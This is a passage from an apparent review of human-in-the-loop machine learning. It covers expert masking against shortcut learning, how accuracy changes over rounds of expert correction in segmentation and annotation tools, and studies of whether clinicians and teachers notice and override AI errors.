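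- λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² penalises wrong reasons. *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if the expert marked pixel *j* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or gradient, measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Unmarked pixels add nothing, so the model can use them freely.
- λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ² adds up the squares of all the model's weights θᵢ. Many training methods include this term to keep the weights small, which makes the model's output vary more smoothly.

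The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the penalties count. Developers usually choose such settings by trying several on held-back data, but here those data contain the same shortcut as the training set. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal, which meant setting it to 1,000 in most of their experiments. If λ₁ is far too large, its penalty outweighs the labels and the model does no better than random guessing.

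The researchers tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the ordinary digits scored 55% on this test. Masking the squares restored its ordinary accuracy. In a simpler task with two possible rules, marking only 50 examples, 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training batch included some of them.

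### CAIPI: changing the marked part and keeping the label

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, use the expert's marks to make new training examples. Their method, CAIPI, works in rounds:

1. The program selects a case that should be informative, usually one where the model is uncertain.
2. It shows the expert the model's prediction and an explanation, which highlights the parts of the input that seem to matter most. The explanation comes from LIME, a program that alters parts of the input and observes how the prediction changes.
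3. If the prediction is wrong, the expert gives the right label. If it is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks that part.
4. The program makes copies of the input in which the marked part is random or comes from another example. Each copy keeps the original label.
5. The program adds the copies to the training set and retrains the model.

If an expert marks a ruler beside a mole as irrelevant, for example, the copies might show the same mole with differently coloured rulers, all with the same diagnosis. The ruler's colour then no longer predicts the label in those copies. Adding such copies works with any kind of model, whereas the gradient penalty needs a model with computable gradients.

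Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on pictures of clothing with the same kind of decoy squares. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% when CAIPI added one altered copy of every training image. The gradient penalty reached 85%, and CAIPI exceeded that with more copies per image. The simulated expert marked every decoy correctly, but a real expert might not.

The method also depends on people spotting bad reasons. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a series of predictions that started out wrong and ended up right. Without explanations, six students thought the system had learned the correct rule. When the explanations highlighted the wrong pixels, only two thought so. The order in which people see good and bad explanations seems to matter little, according to two studies with 713 participants in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025).

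### Does input masking improve accuracy?

In the decoy tests, the shortcut stops working in the test set, so removing it is bound to help. Results on ordinary photographs are less favourable. Satriani and colleagues used 1,830 pictures from COCO, a public collection, half labelled male and half female. They simulated an expert who marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant, five images per round. They compared CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two with an uncorrected model, and measured how much of each explanation's weight fell on the background.

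| Method | Images chosen for feedback | Altered copies per image | Accuracy | Explanation weight on background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | – | 74.6% | 74% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 1 | 75.4% | 70% |
| CAIPI | Confidently right | 5 | 66.1% | 58% |
| Gradient penalty | Confidently right | – | 71.1% | 67% |
| Both combined | Confidently right | 1 | 73.3% | 51% |
| Both combined | Uncertain | 3 | 62.9% | 71% |

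The table shows some of the 22 settings tested. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22. The largest gain was 0.8 percentage points, or about two pictures in a test set of 257. In the worst result, shown in the last row, the model lost almost 12 points and its explanations still fell mostly on the background.

A loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the masking failed. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so a background that helped predict the right answer in training probably did so in the test as well. A model that stopped using the background would lose that information, but might still do better on pictures from elsewhere. Satriani and colleagues did not test whether it would.

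They also report that masking made the errors fairer, because women's share of the misclassified people fell from 53.8% to 52.0% in one CAIPI setting. But the overall error rate in the same setting rose from 25% to 34%, so the share of all test pictures that showed a misclassified woman rose from about 14% to 18%.

In an earlier experiment with real clinicians, Rao, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *IMIL*, trained a network to detect tuberculosis on 530 chest X-rays. After 70 of the 100 passes through the training data, a program picked out the 20 images (3.8% of the training set) that the network had most confidently got wrong. A radiology resident viewed each image under a 16-square grid and selected the squares that mattered for the diagnosis. The program blacked out the other squares and used the masked image in place of the original for the remaining passes. Three residents did this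 separately, each in under half an hour.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 80.4% | 0.832 |
| Resident 1 | 84.6% | 0.857 |
| Resident 2 | 83.5% | 0.853 |
| Resident 3 | 82.4% | 0.858 |
| Random blackout (CutOut) | 79.7% | 0.817 |
| Blending pairs of images (MixUp) | 83.4% | 0.878 |

All three residents improved the model, but the test set had only 132 images, so even the largest gain amounted to five or six images. The model trained with MixUp, which needs no expert, was more accurate than the one corrected by Resident 3 and had a higher AUROC than all three corrected models. CutOut is an inexact control because it blacks out random areas throughout training instead of altering the same 20 images once. Rao and colleagues warn that masking too many images could make the training set unlike the complete X-rays the model will be used on.

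### Does the penalty change what the model uses?

The gradient penalty works by constraining an explanation, and Ross and colleagues state that this changes the model's behaviour only if the explanation describes that behaviour faithfully. A gradient is accurate for tiny changes around one image, but it may reveal little about what happens when the marked part changes a lot, such as when a patch is removed.

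Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, showed the problem with a small example. Each point had two features, and the model was supposed to use only the first. The gradient penalty made the model insensitive to the second feature at every training point, but the decision boundary curved between those points, so the second feature still changed the model's answers. A strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary. For a simpler class of models, they also proved that even if the gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, that feature can still affect the output unless the model is very smooth, and a very smooth model may be too simple to learn the task well.

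Their alternative, much like CAIPI, is to change the marked features during training and penalise any resulting errors. This works less well when the marked area is large. Suppose *D* irrelevant features each match the answer exactly, and one relevant feature matches it with noise of variance 1/*K*. A linear model trained on random changes to the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of only *K*/(*K* + *D*). With *K* = 10 and *D* = 90, that is 10%, leaving 90% on the irrelevant features. A photograph's background contains thousands of pixels, which could be one reason masking it has such mixed results. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining the two approaches.

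Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, changed the penalty instead. Their method penalises the largest gradient found across many versions of each training image that differ only in the marked part. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so they tried three approximations: random sampling, a directed search, and calculating an upper limit. The table compares the upper-limit version with the original penalty. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst.

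| Images | No masks | Original gradient penalty | Upper-limit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with decoy squares | 63.9% / 22.4% | 92.2% / 85.4% | 97.0% / 94.7% |
| Skin lesions with decoy squares | 50.3% / 48.4% | 68.4% / 68.3% | 78.2% / 78.1% |
| Skin lesions, real patches (ISIC) | 82.0% / 51.7% | 72.5% / 63.0% | 85.4% / 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 70.8% / 52.5% | 74.5% / 64.8% | 82.7% / 82.3% |

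On the real skin photographs, the original penalty improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by almost 10 points. Ghitu and colleagues found that it had made the model insensitive to nearly everything in the image, including the lesion. The upper-limit version raised both worst-group and average accuracy. But its accuracy fell quickly when they changed the size of the network, and they did not report results for it on the largest models they used. Random sampling did even better on the skin photographs, with 87.3% average accuracy and 78.2% on the worst group, but its average accuracy on the plants was lower than with no masks.

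They also checked how much of the benefit came from the masks. On the decoy digits, the accuracy of four of the methods did not change with the number of masked images, but it changed a lot with the strength of the ordinary weight penalty. They suspect that this penalty explains much of the earlier methods' success. A fair test of an expert's masks should therefore include a model trained without masks whose weight penalty has been tuned just as carefully.

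Of the mask errors tested, enlarging the masks did the most harm, because it also covered useful parts of the image. Shrinking them had little effect on the new method. An expert who is short of time should probably draw fewer masks and keep each one tight around the irrelevant part.

### Shortcuts that nobody has marked

Even a perfect penalty acts only on what the expert has marked. If a skin model relies on both coloured patches and rulers, and the dermatologist notices only the patches, the model can still use the rulers. It may even rely on them more. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. Ghitu and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their own method.

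Ross and colleagues propose a way to search for shortcuts without any marks. A program trains a model, masks the features that model relied on most, and trains another that has to find a different rule. It repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, and an expert then chooses the model whose reasons make the most sense. On the decoy digits, the second model already avoided the squares and recovered normal accuracy, although some later models used the squares again. The method still depends on the expert to recognise a good reason, and it might not produce any model that has one.

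*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) uses no expert masks. Its network learns which regions to keep from the image labels alone, on the assumption that a network forced to choose a few regions will choose the ones that generalise best. The paper reports better accuracy on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. However, if a background predicts the label as well as the bird does in every training image, the labels don't favour the bird over the background. An expert who knows what a bird looks like can supply the missing information, but only for the backgrounds they think to mark.

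## How much does accuracy improve over successive rounds of correction?

Correction may let the expert finish the current case sooner, because the model has already done most of the labelling, and it may improve the model's predictions on new cases. A system can achieve one without the other, so this section reports them separately, as does Sporring's October 2026 review. That review compares ten systems in detail but does not pool their results because the studies measured different things.

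### RootPainter3D: 933 hearts and one physician

The longest run in Sporring's comparison is the RootPainter3D experiment by Smith and colleagues. One physician corrected the model's outline of the heart on 933 CT scans while the model kept training on the corrections. The physician also outlined ten of the hearts by hand before the run and another ten after it, using Eclipse, a standard treatment-planning program.

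The model started from random weights, so correcting its outlines was slower at first than drawing by hand. The time per heart fell below the manual average after about 110 hearts, so a clinic with only 100 hearts to outline would have finished sooner by drawing them all by hand. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. Part of the early delay arose because the physician corrected every slice in RootPainter3D but drew only every third slice in Eclipse and let the program fill in the rest.

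The model's predictions on new hearts improved too. The researchers compared the model's outline of each new heart with the physician's corrected version. The first outline had a Dice score of 0.2, and from the 300th heart onward the vast majority scored above 0.98. Over the whole run, the average error in the calculated radiation dose to the heart fell from 0.3 to 0.12 gray.

These Dice scores make the model look better than it was, because each corrected outline began as the model's own. The hearts that the physician had also drawn by hand give a fairer test:

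| Outlines compared | Average Dice |
|---|---|
| Prediction and hand-drawn outline | 0.945 |
| Corrected prediction and hand-drawn outline | 0.952 |
| Prediction and corrected prediction | 0.991 |

These averages probably describe the trained model late in the run, since a single score of 0.2 would have pulled them down. By then, correction brought the outlines only slightly closer to those the same physician drew independently. There may have been little room for improvement, since different annotators scored only 0.931 for agreement with each other in an earlier study that Smith and colleagues cite.

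Other things changed during the run besides the corrections. The physician gained practice with the program. The researchers had also designed the software to restart training from new random weights whenever progress stalled, but this feature did not work for the first 478 hearts, so some of the later improvement may come from its repair. The experiment had no second model trained on hearts labelled by hand, so it can't show whether corrections taught the model more than ordinary labels would have.

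### RootPainter: corrections against complete labels

The original RootPainter study, *RootPainter* (Smith, Han and colleagues, 2022), did make that comparison, with models trained to measure chicory roots, count the channels that roots and earthworms leave in soil, and count the nodules on clover roots. Two authors did all the annotation. For each task, they corrected a model's predictions for up to two hours, then spent the same time labelling complete images for a separate model. The table shows how well each model's measurements on other images matched manual ones, as R².

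| Task | Annotator A, corrections | Annotator A, complete labels | Annotator B, corrections | Annotator B, complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Soil channels | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Nodules | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Corrections did better than complete labels in four of the six comparisons, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The annotators always made the corrections first, so they already knew the task when they labelled complete images. This may have favoured the complete labels.

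After 30 minutes, the models trained on complete labels were ahead on average, but the corrected models overtook them soon after the annotators' break at the one-hour mark. Smith and colleagues suspect that correction starts slowly because a new model makes so many errors that the annotator has to mark nearly as much as in complete labelling, while also waiting for each prediction. Later, the annotator can accept many images unchanged and focus on those that still contain errors. R² rose significantly with annotation time for the corrected models but not for those trained on complete labels.

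Accuracy did not improve steadily in some runs. In annotator B's work on soil channels, the model's accuracy on each new image seemed to fall towards the end. Some errors were also easier to fix by other means than by more correction. The weakest corrected model, with an R² of 0.69 on nodules, had counted many tiny specks as nodules. Ignoring everything smaller than 284 pixels raised its R² to about 0.9, although the researchers found that cut-off by trying many values on the same test images.

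### Cellpose 2.0: what does retraining contribute?

Pachitariu and Stringer (2022), in *Cellpose 2.0*, recorded how many cells an annotator had to draw on each new microscope image. They retrained the model between images, which took less than a minute. On images of breast tissue, the annotator drew 82 cells on the first image, 32 on the second and a total of 53 on the last three. On images of cultured cells, the annotator drew 52 of 127 cells (41%) on the first image and 18 of 293 (6%) on the fifth.

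Pretraining contributed to the saving in these runs, whose totals are in the earlier section on relabelling. Sporring also gives the counts for a model that started without pretraining, so the effect of pretraining can be separated out.

| How the annotator worked | Starting model | Tissue cells drawn | Cultured cells drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew every cell before any training | Either | 663 | 897 |
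| Corrected each image, then retrained | Untrained | 370 | 528 |
| Corrected each image, then retrained | Pretrained | 167 | 158 |

Correcting and retraining reduced the amount of manual drawing by a little over 40%, even when the model started untrained. Starting from a pretrained model removed more than half of the remaining drawing. A laboratory whose images are very different from the pretraining data will therefore probably save less than the headline figures.

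The annotator labelled three test images of each type twice to measure predictions on new images, with the second copy flipped to make it harder to remember. The agreement between the two sets of labels served as an upper limit for the model. The pretrained, corrected model came close to that limit after the annotator had drawn 100 to 200 cells. The model worked well for this annotator, but the test did not measure how well it would work for others.

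In a separate experiment, Pachitariu and Stringer fine-tuned the pretrained model on existing labels to see how much data it needed. They scored it by dividing the number of correctly outlined cells by the total number of correct, false and missed cells. On one tissue image, the score was 0.36 before fine-tuning, 0.68 after training on four small images and 0.76 after training on 16. The score was also 0.76 after training on all 524 available images.

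### When time saved and later accuracy diverge

XpertLoop (Jaiswal et al., 2026) retrains a segmentation model from scratch in each loop on all the scans experts have corrected so far. According to Sporring, the study covers 1,941 CT and MRI scans from ten datasets. Correcting the model's kidney outlines took up to 90.3% less time than drawing them by hand, but for tumours the saving was at most 48.2%. Tumours vary more from patient to patient, which probably makes them harder to predict.

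Each timed task had only one radiologist, who corrected outlines from the finished model, so the savings exclude the work of the earlier loops. The researchers estimated that the tumour model would save $5.63 per examination, but their 95% range ran from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09. The estimate also excludes the cost of developing and running the system.

XpertLoop's results also depended on which scans the experts corrected next. On the organ tasks, choosing scans by a combination of organ size and model uncertainty led to strong accuracy in fewer loops than choosing at random. Choosing by uncertainty alone sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

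A study of microscopy SAM, a segmentation tool that Archit and colleagues published in 2025, shows why finished annotations are a poor guide to later accuracy. Five people used it and Cellpose to outline organoids, which are small clusters of cells grown to resemble an organ. Sporring reports these averages:

| Tool | Time per organoid | Accuracy of the finished annotations | Accuracy on test images |
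|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy SAM, fine-tuned | 0.7 seconds | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Cellpose | 0.7 seconds | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Both tools were far faster than manual outlining, which took 6.7 seconds per organoid. Cellpose produced better annotations, but microscopy SAM did better on the test images. Sporring cautions that the study does not prove a significant reversal in the tools' ranking, and with five annotators the averages could shift. A laboratory that only wanted these organoids outlined would still have reason to choose Cellpose, while one that wanted a model for thousands more images might choose microscopy SAM.

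Correcting and retraining a model may also be slower than using a tool that is already available. Sporring describes a study by Dendukuri and colleagues in which two trained annotators labelled surgical videos. Manual labelling took 6.34 minutes per video, correcting a model that was retrained along the way took 3.56 minutes, and labelling with help from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, took 1.60 minutes.

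### Rounds of correction within a single case

An expert can also correct one case repeatedly while the model's weights stay fixed. *Multi-Metric Clinical Validation of an Auto-Contour Refinement Tool in Head-and-Neck Radiotherapy* (Scharn, 2026) tested a program that works this way on throat tumours. The user scribbles on one slice of a scan to mark tumour or healthy tissue, and the model redraws the outline in three dimensions. The corrections don't carry over to the next patient, so the results concern only the case being corrected.

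Six students without clinical expertise outlined six tumours twice, once with the program and once with a manual brush. They had to match the correct outline, which stayed on the screen throughout. Scharn left one student out of the numerical analysis.

Accuracy improved quickly at first with the program. In the first 5% of the session, the students made 27.4% of their total improvement in Dice with the program and 6.4% with the brush. In one patient, the model had wrongly included an area above the tumour, and all the students tried to remove it with a scribble. The model removed part of that area but also deleted real tumour, so Dice fell from 0.865 to 0.759. Without this patient, the early share was 47% with the program and 6% with the brush.

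After the first few scribbles, progress with the program slowed and Dice sometimes fell. This happened mostly at the top and bottom of the tumour, around air cavities and after mistaken scribbles. Distortion from dental implants also caused errors. Dice rose more slowly but more steadily with the brush and ended higher, averaging 0.948 compared with 0.930 for the program.

A scribble can change slices the user isn't looking at, while a brush stroke changes only the pixels it covers. Changing other slices helps when much of the outline is wrong, but is more likely to make the outline worse once most of it is right. The results suggest starting with scribbles and switching to the brush for the last details. Scharn concludes that clinicians will still need to refine complex slices by hand.

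### Film restoration: four rounds on one film

Some home movies from the late 1920s and 1930s recorded colour on black-and-white film. Rows of tiny lenses on the film split the light into stripes for red, green and blue. To recover the colours, software must find the edges of each lens, and a misplaced edge produces false colours. *A Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning Framework for Color Reconstruction of Lenticular Films* (Sinha, Kleist and Trumpy, 2026) describes a program that lets a restorer shift or tilt the edges, crop a frame to its reliable part, or discard it. The program then fine-tunes the original model on the approved frames and reprocesses the whole film.

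The paper says that this process typically settles within two to three cycles. The one film in the evaluation, shot in 1930, took four:

1. The expert shifted, tilted or cropped about 265 frames, 11% of the film.
2. The expert mostly cropped frames and shifted the edges in very few.
3. The expert only cropped the borders.
4. The expert corrected nothing and added about 165 frames (7%) that already looked very good.

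The expert did less work in later rounds, and the kind of work also changed. Almost all the relabelling, which meant shifting or tilting the edges, took place in the first round. Cropping doesn't relabel edges and only masks the unreliable part of a frame. The frames added in the fourth round were the model's own output, which the expert had approved without changes.

Nobody knows the film's true colours, so Sinha and colleagues judged the results by eye. They show four frames before correction, after the first round and after the fourth. The first round removed most of the false colour, and the remaining patches had largely gone by the fourth. The pictures don't show how much each later round contributed. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that other films, or a less experienced restorer, might need a different number of rounds.

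### Camera traps: when new species keep arriving

A wildlife survey keeps producing new photographs, and the mix of species in them changes. Miao and Liu (2022), in *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for artificial augmented intelligence*, summarise an experiment they had published a year earlier with photographs from automatic cameras in a national park in Mozambique. They trained a model on part of the collection, then gave it a second part that included species it had never seen. The program accepted the model's confident predictions, sent the rest to people for labelling, and then updated the model on both sets of labels.

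The model was confident about 72.2% of the photographs in the second part, and 90.2% of those predictions were right. Out of 1,000 photographs, people would label 278, and about 71 of the 722 accepted predictions would be wrong. The true number of errors may be lower, because wildlife experts found that many of the apparent errors were mistakes by the students and volunteers who had supplied the original labels. The program sent 82.6% of the new species' photographs to people. The model's confident labels for the rest were necessarily wrong, because it had no category for those species yet.

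Miao and Liu argue that researchers should measure how much human work a system saves, because new species will always require more labels. But developers can increase the saving by lowering the confidence threshold, which usually lets through more errors, so the saving means little without the accuracy of the accepted predictions. The experiment included only one update, so it can't show whether the saving would grow over later rounds.

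### Why do the gains shrink?

Common errors appear early. If an error occurs in a share *p* of all images, the chance that an expert meets it at least once in *n* images is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An expert who checks 50 images has a 99% chance of seeing a type of error that affects one image in ten, about a 40% chance for one that affects one in 100, and a 5% chance for one that affects one in 1,000. Early corrections therefore mostly fix frequent errors, which raises average accuracy the most.

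Rare errors can still matter a great deal. In the last 600 hearts of the RootPainter3D run, only two predictions scored below 0.9 against the corrected outline. Both patients had a large tumour next to the heart, so the heart was also likely to receive a high dose of radiation. An error that affects one heart in 300 hardly changes the average, and a set of 50 hearts would have only a 15% chance of including an affected heart.

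As the model improves, the expert also has fewer errors to correct. In the first section's example, the expert fixed 60 errors per 1,000 cases when the model was 90% accurate, but would fix only 12 if it were 98% accurate. The expert would then have to review 5,000 cases to make another 60 corrections.

The errors that remain may take longer to find. Sporring describes a study by Benenson and colleagues in which 100 full-time annotators corrected outlines of objects in three rounds, with up to four clicks in each. The average time per outline rose from 10.8 seconds in the first round to 11.7 in the second and 11.9 in the third. The increase is small and has no reported margin of error, but it is consistent with small errors being harder to spot. Looking at an outline and deciding to change nothing still took about four seconds, so checking 1,000 perfect outlines would take more than an hour.

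Finally, the remaining errors may be matters of opinion. The annotator in the Cellpose experiment noticed that the model's later mistakes were "becoming more subjective" and often came from unclear parts of the image. They kept correcting these mistakes to give the model a consistent style, so in later rounds the model learned one person's preferences as well as the task.

### What limits these studies?

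Most of the runs had one or two annotators. With only one, nobody can tell how much of the saving comes from the model and how much from that person's growing skill. The two RootPainter annotators also knew the software well and had an interest in its success. Other users might correct more slowly or mark different errors.

Some studies replace people with simulated clicks, which usually land on the largest remaining error, but real users are less predictable. Sporring cites RClicks, a project that collected 475,544 real clicks and used them to build a more realistic simulation. Its simulated user needed about 5% to 29% more clicks than the conventional one to reach the same accuracy.

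The rule for stopping can distort the result too. XpertLoop stopped when the average Dice score on the test set improved by less than 2%. The test set therefore helped decide which model counted as final, so it was no longer an independent check. Other projects stop for practical reasons. *NN-assisted image analysis for quantifying intracellular Trypanosoma cruzi infection*, a study of the parasite that causes Chagas disease, repeated the Cellpose procedure until all the training images had been annotated, which doesn't show that the model had stopped improving.

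Each trajectory also follows just one order of cases. Torpey and colleagues tested sets of ten images in 100 random orders, using a model that takes finished images as examples for later ones. Order mattered most when the simulated user made few clicks. The gap in Dice between the best and worst orders was about six percentage points wider with five clicks per image than with 20. A run may therefore seem to improve quickly because it began with useful images.

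Few studies follow correction over many rounds. The Cellpose annotator corrected five images of each type, the film restorer worked through four rounds, and the camera-trap model was updated once. RootPainter3D continued for much longer, but it involved one physician, one organ and scans from one hospital. A hospital that plans to keep correcting and updating a model for years therefore has little direct evidence about how the model's accuracy will change.

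## How often do experts notice and fix the errors?

To fix a model's error, an expert has to look at the wrong output, recognise that it is wrong, decide to override it and supply the right answer. If any step fails, the delivered output still contains an error, which may also enter the training data. Most experiments measure only one or two of these steps, which is partly why their results can seem to conflict.

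### Four steps between an error and its correction

The first section used *d* for the share of errors that the expert fixes. It is the product of four probabilities:

*d* = P(seen) × P(recognised, if seen) × P(overridden, if recognised) × P(right answer, if overridden)

Suppose a radiologist views 95% of a model's wrong outlines, recognises 60% of those as wrong, overrides 80% of those and redraws 90% of those correctly. The radiologist fixes only 41% of the errors. Perfect recognition would raise this to 68%, but viewing every outline would raise it only to 43%. The detection rate covers the first three steps (viewing, recognising and overriding). Output masking also needs only those three, because the expert doesn't have to supply an answer.

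Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. It can lead a reviewer to leave a case unchecked, or to defer to the system even after noticing something odd. Anchoring pulls the reviewer's own judgment towards the suggested answer. A teacher who sees a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 may decide that 5 is about right and miss the error, or may notice it but raise the mark only to 6 when the work deserves 8. A colleague's mark can have the same effect.

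The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say meaningful oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Knowledge and time mostly help reviewers recognise an error, while authority and the ability to intervene matter once they have recognised it.

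### EduPanel: planted errors in scores for teaching videos

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured whether experts notice errors by planting some in an AI system's scores. The system, EduPanel, uses a language model to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without seeing the system's scores. They then saw each of its scores with a rationale, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but not that its scores had been altered.

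The analysis covered 26 planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of them. They also gave ratings this low to 10% of the system's correct scores, the false-alarm rate. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, the largest the scale allows. They caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%).

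Real errors may be harder to catch than these planted ones. Dong and colleagues left out eight others because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting them took knowledge from outside the video. One video on cell division put DNA copying in the wrong phase. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation in their first round, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge it. If EduPanel had missed the mistake too, the experts probably wouldn't have corrected it.

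The experts gave their own scores before seeing the system's and rarely changed them afterwards. They revised 21% of their scores where the system's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating, but an expert who spotted a planted error had good reason to keep their own rating. On a platform where the system's score stands unless someone overrides it, doing nothing would have let the error through. When experts did revise a score where the system's was a planted error, 17% of the revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the reference standard.

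Seeing the system's unaltered scores seemed to help. The experts' average error on those items fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. No group rescored the videos without the AI, so some of that gain may come from a second look at them. The reference standard also came from one researcher who had read the system's comments. Measured against the experts' own blind scores, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

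### Teachers who could work out the right mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made errors much easier to recognise, so their experiment mostly tests whether teachers choose to override them. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then gave their own mark.

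The table shows the average gap between the teachers' marks and the fair mark. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have a gap of 3.

| Suggested mark | Gap when a colleague suggested it | Gap when an AI suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

On average, the teachers removed about half of the harsh error and less than half of the lenient one, even though they could work out the fair mark by counting. The averages don't show whether most teachers corrected part of the error or whether some gave the fair mark and others kept the 5.

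After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. It made no clear difference for lenient marks, but that estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from −0.63 to 0.41. Most of the gap appeared even when teachers thought a colleague had suggested the mark. Either anchoring or the teachers' own marking habits could explain this, and the experiment had no group that marked the work without a suggestion, which would have helped tell the two apart.

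Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference mainly to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI grader was. That explanation is uncertain because the teachers were asked about these qualities only after they had given their marks, and on average they rated the AI's ability lower than a human's in both situations. The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Not all the differences between groups were reliable, but the results give no reason to assume that people who are comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

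### An AI that became less reliable

Reviewers of a model that changes over time also need to notice when it gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial that tested this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

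In the last block every answer from the AI was wrong, so physicians who scored 58% must have overridden more than half of its answers, even though the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. When the AI was at its most accurate, at 90%, physicians scored 81%, although they could have scored about 90% by accepting every answer. They must have changed at least one in ten of its right answers to wrong ones, and more than that if they also fixed some of its errors.

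One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is a common proposal for reducing anchoring, because a reviewer's first judgment can't depend on a prediction they haven't seen. It did not improve accuracy here. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The mismatched cues may have led the physicians who judged first to wrong answers, which they then kept. With so few participants, some of the difference could also be chance.

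The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice, and a slower decline might be harder to notice.

### Physicians who could learn from the outcomes

Some errors show up only in a pattern of results across cases. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a pattern. They analysed responses from 223 people who said they worked as doctors, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. The participant chose whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered.

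The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug did nothing. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for patients with each label from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
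|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, which shaped the evidence they saw. With the useless drug, the average participant treated about 23 of the "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover, but treated only 11 of the others and saw about eight recover. The recovery rate was the same, but the first group produced twice as many apparent successes. Participants had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug did nothing, and the "highly sensitive" group included only six or seven untreated patients. Participants who gave the useless drug to more patients also tended to rate it as more effective.

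The same thing can happen to an expert who corrects a real model. If a clinician acts on a risk score, their decisions partly determine which outcomes are available to check the score against.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the participants knew nothing else about the disease and had not been told whether the AI was experimental. That could justify following the labels for the first few patients, but it is a weaker justification for the final ratings, when participants were judging results they had just seen. The pattern may have little to do with AI itself. The researchers had earlier found it in members of the public, in a version of the experiment that did not present the labels as an AI's work. In the experiment with the effective drug, participants' attitudes to AI did not predict how strongly they followed the labels.

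### When overriding makes the result worse

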